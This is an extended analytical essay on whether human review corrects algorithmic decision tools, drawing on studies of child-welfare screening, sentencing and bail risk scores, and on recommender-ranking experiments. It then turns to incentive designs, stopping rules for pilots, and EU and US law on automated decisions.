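Many governments consider an algorithm acceptable if a person reviews its decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on such review. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, a restriction that agencies can get around by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stress that staff must keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. They don't define it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the tool, understand how it works and weigh other information.

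Green argues that people are mostly bad at correcting automated tools. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. People may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Studies have found that the bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Explanations can worsen the bias by leading people to trust a recommendation more, even when it is wrong. Police in London judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also overrule good advice, and Green cites evidence that American judges often reject recommendations to release defendants.

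His other, political objection is that a rule requiring human review reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. When the tool fails, the agency can blame whoever was using it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the face-matching software was wrong 96% of the time.

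Green finds the same problem in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, so the court needed to decide whether the scores were good enough to change one.

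Green proposes that agencies justify a tool before they adopt it, which he calls institutional oversight. He would ban some uses, such as police face recognition, however accurate the software became. For other uses, an agency would explain in writing how much discretion the decision needs and whether the tool is trustworthy, including whether its label is a valid measure of what matters. If the agency planned to rely on reviewers, it would have to test people working with the tool, first members of the public in a laboratory and then practitioners. It would publish the results, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

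This process has a better chance of catching a bad target than case-by-case review, because someone has to defend the label before the tool affects anyone. It could still fail if a council cared mainly about savings. Green's evidence on overrides also has a weakness, because in much of it, an override counts as a mistake if it makes a prediction less accurate. An official who overruled a tool because it was predicting the wrong thing would therefore seem to have made a mistake.

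### Screeners who caught a software fault

Green mentions an important exception to his evidence. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the software marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

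A software fault then put wrong values, often zeros, into some of the calculations. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the ones workers had seen. If workers had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated referrals with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the correct score was.

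They did not. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Their choices seem to have been sound, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the referrals that the software had wrongly marked as mandatory, not much below the 66% for all referrals marked mandatory.

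De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Workers could check the original records, which the fault had not affected. They knew how to read those records because they had done the job before the tool arrived, and the county let them disagree with the score. They also saw no explanation of the score. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged them from opening the records.

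The study mainly compares workers' decisions with the correctly calculated score, which predicts removal from home and further referrals. It therefore shows that workers can correct a faulty calculation, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would notice that those outcomes are a poor proxy for maltreatment.

### Judges with aims that the score left out

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, but judges had the final say. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion from jail or prison. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores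 clearly influenced judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, using difference-in-differences, the same method as the WISeR study. Judges became harsher towards people with high scores and more lenient towards people with low scores, but the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

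Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

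These judges were arguably correcting the target, because the score measured only the risk of reoffending, while a sentence also depends on blame. Stevenson and Doleac add that earlier researchers, including Kleinberg and colleagues in their bail study, may have mistaken such choices for prediction errors.

But the same discretion also contributed to racial disparities, which grew in the courts where the scores had most influence. One reason for the growth was that Black defendants had higher scores. Another was that judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring White defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score. Following advice for some people but not others is a form of "selective adherence", a term Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use in a 2023 article on public-sector decisions, cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

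Judges also told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A score can change those consequences. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet their sentences fell overall. The researchers suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient.

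### One bail tool in two states

The Public Safety Assessment, whose thresholds Wang and colleagues criticised, calculates its scores from a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. Each place uses its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation. In the tool's first randomised trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases.

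The two groups had almost identical outcomes. Without the scores, the judge released 705 of 943 defendants on a signature alone, and 218 of those 705 later missed a court date. With the scores, the judge released 705 of 948 on a signature alone, and 221 later missed a court date.

Using slightly updated data from the same trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether the scores made the judge more accurate. They counted two kinds of error, setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well after release and releasing someone who then behaved badly:

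errors = (all who would behave well if released − those released who did) + those released who behaved badly

Nobody can observe what share of all defendants would have behaved well if released, but random assignment makes that share the same, on average, in both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's. The scores made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. Following the recommendations automatically would have led to more errors for missed court dates and violent crime, largely because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

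In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial of the tool, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table gives shares of all cases in each group.

| | Dane County, no scores | Dane County, scores | Utah, no scores | Utah, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Cash bail against advice to release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
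| Release against the tool's advice | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

The tool was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin but much more lenient than the judges in Utah. Seeing the scores made Utah's judges somewhat more lenient, but they still set cash bail for 72% of the people the tool recommended for release. The Wisconsin judge, in Dane County, held a hearing where lawyers could add facts about the defendant. Utah's judges decided from written files without hearing from anyone, so they had less information of their own to weigh against the score.

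Imai and colleagues argue that such a score gives a judge only part of the information needed, because it estimates what a defendant will do if released but not how bail would change that. Suppose defendant A has a 40% chance of rearrest if released and 38% with cash bail, while B has a 25% chance if released and 5% with bail. The score rates A as the greater risk, although bail would reduce B's chance of rearrest by 20 percentage points and A's by only 2. A judge could not learn this even by checking every fact behind both scores.

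The Dane County result seems to conflict with Angelova and colleagues' finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. But the algorithms and courts were different. A judge's overrides may improve on a simple points system and still do worse than a better model.

### Checking a language model's work

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model classified defendants in the Dane County cases less accurately than the judge did. This result is a reason not to replace the judge with the model, but it doesn't show whether a judge would catch the model's mistakes.

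The invented football match in West Midlands Police's report suggests that some reviewers won't correct a tool's errors. Police could measure how often officers miss errors by using the deliberate ones that Axon's report-writing software can insert. If the software adds 200 false statements and officers remove 150, they have caught 75% of them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, though, and this test would not show whether a report left out something important that nobody said aloud.

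### When review has helped

The screeners in Allegheny County had an easier problem than the judges because they could look up a missing record of past abuse, while the judges had to predict what a defendant would do. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, and that people making forecasts more often ignore good advice.

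The studies also measure success differently. If a Virginia judge is lenient with a 19-year-old who has a high risk score, the decision counts as a failure when success means less reoffending, but it may be right given how much blame someone that young deserves. Anyone who wants to know whether review works has to choose a standard first, and it should not simply be the tool's own target.

People rely on a tool more under time pressure and less when they have to answer for their decisions. Green reports that, in experiments, people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Experience may be harder to preserve. The Allegheny data end 17 months after the tool came into use, and workers who have never done the job without a score may be less able to tell when one is wrong.

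Human review does least to correct a tool's target when nobody collects the reviewers' disagreements. Bristol's staff protected some children from bad scores by ignoring the scores, but that did not improve the model. If dozens of nurses overrule a care-management tool for the same sort of patient, their decisions are evidence that the label is wrong, but someone with the power to change the label has to see those decisions.

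## What has brought targets closer to needs?

The most direct way to bring a tool closer to people's needs is to change its target, for example by retraining a care-management tool to predict illness instead of cost. Much of the experimental evidence on changing targets comes from social media feeds, because large experiments are easier to run there.

### Ranking by date or quality

The simplest alternative to ranking for engagement is to show the newest posts first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, describes a test of this. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over three months, those users spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. But the share of untrustworthy content in their feeds was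 70% higher on Facebook and 20% higher on Instagram, probably because the ranked feeds had also been demoting poor content.

Switching to a chronological feed doesn't undo the effects of earlier ranking. In a seven-week experiment on X, described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), people with the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

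Most large platforms therefore keep their predictions of engagement and add other measures to the formula. One is a quality score, which is the same for every reader and lowers the rank of posts such as clickbait. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than among users without the change. Facebook instead removed some quality scores for a random group of users. They were slightly more active after a month but less active after two years.

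Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, so a company that relied on those tests would reject some changes that would benefit it later. Both companies also judged these changes by how much people used the product. A quality score that made people happier but reduced their time online would fail such a test no matter how long the test ran.

### Asking people what they value

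A platform can also ask people about individual posts, train a model to predict their answers and add the prediction to the ranking formula. Facebook tried this in 2020 by asking users whether a post was worth their time. Using the predicted answers to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test.

What people say they want can differ sharply from what gets engagement. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults had curated with an engagement-ranked feed. The curated feeds overlapped with the engagement-ranked one less than a random order did, so these people's stated preferences partly ran against engagement. The curated feeds also contained about as much content from across the political divide as the engagement-ranked one, although giving people what they ask for could in principle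 leave them reading only their own side.

The main practical difficulty is that few people answer surveys. Someone who sees 200 posts a day and answers one question a month has rated one post in 6,000. Survey feedback is "extremely sparse", as Meta (2026) puts it, so a model has to predict nearly all the answers from other data. One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, explaining about 4% of the variation.

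Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a model for short videos. Viewers answer the question "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Because answers are few, the model estimates everyone else's using Meta's existing predictions of behaviour. According to Social Media Today, Meta says its recommendations now match users' true interests more than 70% of the time, up from 48.3%. Meta also claims higher engagement, retention and satisfaction.

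These are the company's own figures, and the question covers only part of what people need. A man watching a cooking video at two in the morning may truthfully say that it matches his interests, even though he would rather have gone to bed.

Surveys about posts are harder to manipulate than likes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports that 32 of 100 respondents said they had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what others saw. If 1,000 campaigners each view 100 posts a day, they can give up to 100,000 likes. But if the platform asks about one view in 1,000, they will answer only about 100 questions, on posts they didn't choose.

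The company can still game a survey through its wording. Cunningham and colleagues note that "worth your time" is a low bar, and that staff can try questions until an innocuous one supports a change they already want. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Publishers could also learn to make posts that merely look worthwhile, as they learned to attract comments.

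Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that an app should sometimes recommend nothing. In one version of their rule, it suggests an outing only if:

probability that (enjoyment − cost of the trip) is at least 0 ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose an app expects a woman to get $30 of enjoyment from a restaurant across town and $25 from a nearby café. The trips cost her $25 and $10. If the errors in both forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20, the chance that she comes out ahead is about 60% for the restaurant and 77% for the café. An app that ranked by expected enjoyment would suggest the restaurant, but with α at 70% it would suggest the café, and with α at 80% neither. Uğurel and Yabe have tested their rules only on simulated travellers. A real app would first have to estimate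 how much people enjoy their outings, which clicks don't measure well.

### Feeds that reduce political hostility

Platforms can also rank posts by whether people on opposing sides approve of them. Suppose 90% of one party's supporters and 10% of the other's like post A, while 45% of each like post B. Post A has the higher average approval, 50% to 45%, but post B wins by 45% to 10% if the platform ranks by the lower of the two figures. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with politically diverse support tended to be of much higher quality. However, such a rule can bury a justified complaint from a minority because most other people don't want to hear it.

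*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a more targeted change on X. A browser extension reordered each participant's feed as it loaded, so the study didn't need the company's permission. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and the extension moved posts with at least four of them up or down.

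The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the reordering began after the third day. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Among the 727 people in the part that demoted hostile posts, those with the altered feed ended up 2.1 points warmer than those with the normal one (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). In a parallel experiment with 529 people, adding hostile posts made participants 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American hostility between parties. People also reported feeling less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the warmer feelings last.

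The researchers found no significant effect on engagement and think any effect would be small. However, people liked 4.15% of posts in the calmer feed, compared with 4.96% in the normal one, or about a sixth fewer. That difference could be due to chance, but a company would want a larger trial before ruling out a real effect.

Demoting posts also raises a worry about censorship. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, correctly told Northeastern University that they "didn't remove anything", but participants saw 91% fewer of the hostile posts, so for most readers demotion was nearly the same as removal.

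Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the normal feeds with five alternatives:

- Move up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Do the same, but also move down insults and outrage.
- Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the two parties.
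- Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Only the second and fifth had a significant effect on polarisation on their own, so the trial gives little support to cross-party approval in particular. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. The subtitle's claim of less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement" therefore fits X better than Facebook or Reddit.

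Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy or knowledge of the news. A democracy may need less hostility between parties, but an individual reader doesn't necessarily want that from a feed. The extension also worked only on desktop computers. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be bigger if a platform made the change for everyone, since writers would then have a reason to post different things.

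The combined index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, an effect so small that a simple comparison would need about 21,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to go to bed. It had 28 celebrities record friendly videos telling viewers it was late. For a random tenth of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

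During the campaign, users assigned to it spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall, although only 18% of them were shown a reminder. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender data it lacked about users' interests. Suppose the system wrongly estimates that a woman has little interest in celebrities. It rarely shows her celebrity videos, so it collects almost no evidence that the estimate is wrong. The campaign then puts a celebrity video in her feed, and she watches it. The system updates its estimate and shows her more videos that celebrity fans tend to like, and she stays up later.

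The later feeds fit this explanation. After the campaign ended, games and anime, which often appear in the feeds of people who like celebrity videos, took up a larger share of the feed than in the comparison group, while books and cars took up a smaller share. Live-stream viewing, which a different part of the app handles, did not change, so the celebrities probably hadn't just made people fonder of the app. But Luo and colleagues couldn't observe the system's estimates directly. Celebrity content rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, but the differences between user groups were not statistically significant.

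The campaign changed the data the recommender learned from but not its target. The system still favoured whatever people were likely to watch, so better information about their tastes made it better at keeping them watching. A platform that wanted people to sleep could instead have given predicted views less weight after 1 a.m., though it would have lost some advertising revenue.

Higher use after a welfare measure isn't always a bad sign. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, people can watch for longer because videos are better or because they are more moreish. Luo and colleagues describe the change as better matching between users and content, but they did not measure welfare, and more viewing at 3 a.m. is weak evidence of a benefit.

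Companies also choose which welfare measures to keep. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention and that others were not. If a company keeps only the survey questions that correlate with retention, its surveys will gradually become another way of predicting engagement.

### Paying for correct decisions

Government agencies can change a target by changing what their contracts pay for. Medicare's WISeR pilot pays review companies for denials, but an agency could pay them for correct decisions instead.

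| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Useless treatments refused, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Needed treatments refused, out of 900 | 60 | 5 |
| Payment at $230 per denial | $34,500 | $17,250 |
| Payment at $20 per correct decision, minus $100 per mistake | $11,600 | $15,800 |

Company A earns twice as much as B when the contract pays for denials, but B earns more when the contract pays for accuracy. The agency can also set different penalties for the two kinds of mistake, which forces it to say how bad a wrongful refusal is. But somebody independent has to find out which decisions were correct. Checking a random sample would keep the cost down.

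The United States once did something similar in its food-aid programme, SNAP. Under a 2002 law, the federal government shared $48 million a year among states that performed well. Half was for accurate payments, $6 million was for making few mistakes when refusing or ending benefits, and the rest was for deciding quickly and reaching more eligible people. Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018, and the charges states now face depend only on payment errors.

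The bonuses also gave states a reason to hide mistakes. The Justice Department alleged that Virginia and Wisconsin used a consultant's methods to make their payment error rates look lower, and each state paid about $7 million to settle the claims in 2017. An organization that is paid for accuracy should therefore not also measure it.

### Trials, published errors and stopping rules

A trial can show whether a tool helps the people affected if it records what happens to them. The bail trial in Dane County counted missed court dates and new arrests as well as judges' decisions. Such trials take time and involve many cases. A trial needs about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some harm from 4% to 5%. The purpose of a trial is to find out whether a new tool is beneficial, so any officials who object that it is unfair to give it to only some people are assuming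 the result.

Published error rates cost less and can cover every case. The Department of Agriculture's figures on mistakes in refusing or ending SNAP benefits showed a problem in Utah that the state's payment error rate did not. Since 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to publish how many requests they deny and how many denials they reverse on appeal. The count of reversals leaves out wrongful denials that nobody appealed. SNAP's method is better because reviewers examine a sample of refusals whether or not anyone complained.

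Publishing a bad figure doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, so an agency should decide before a pilot what result would end it. Under the law that allows pilots such as WISeR, Medicare must change or end a pilot unless it expects the pilot to cut spending without reducing the quality of care, or to improve quality without raising spending. In March 2025, Medicare announced that it would end four pilots early. But the law sets no figure for quality, so officials can decide what counts as a reduction after they have seen the savings.

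A precise rule would be easy to write. Medicare could have independent doctors check 200 randomly chosen denials and end the pilot if 17 or more were wrong. This rule would end the pilot about 98% of the time if 13% of all denials were wrong, the rate federal reviewers found in Medicare Advantage, and about 2% of the time if 5% were wrong. The main objection is that early problems, such as Innovaccer's unfinished software, might end a pilot that would have improved. An agency could allow for that by starting the count after a few months, on a date fixed in advance. Amsterdam abandoned a tool after a bad pilot, but the city did not yet depend on the tool or on savings from it.

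### What the law requires

Most law on automated decisions governs procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give people notice, reasons and a hearing before it ends their welfare payments. A hearing can correct a mistake about one person. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. An official could correct that record after a hearing, but the form would still contain the wrong question for the next amputee.

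American law also constrains the choice of target to some extent, because government rules often need a rational basis, meaning they must help achieve the government's stated goal. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* compares a rule without one to a coach picking runners by the colour of their shoes, which would be no better if done consistently. In 2016, a federal court in Idaho found that the state's formula for setting disability care budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process, and ordered the state to fix it. But courts usually defer to the government on whether a rule is rational, and private companies have no equivalent duty.

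The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows a computer alone to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Unless a law authorises the decision and sets its own safeguards, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". Because these limits are procedural, a company could train a model on a poor label and still comply, provided that a person genuinely made the decision.

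The EU's AI Act goes further. It classes many tools as high-risk, including those that decide who gets public benefits, score people's creditworthiness or set the price of life and health insurance. Their developers must manage risks, document how the tool works, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights before using one. Most of this is procedure too, but the act also requires developers to examine their assumptions about what the training data are supposed to measure. A developer that used health costs to represent illness would have to state that assumption and look for bias in the data. The act doesn't specify what a tool should be trained to predict, so its effect on targets depends largely on how strictly regulators read that requirement. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027,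 and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

One part of the act does directly restrict what a tool can target. Since February 2025, it has banned tools that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, and it may not cover scores that also use facts such as past offences. If it doesn't cover such a score, the tool would count as high-risk, and its developer would have until December 2027 to comply with the rules for such tools.
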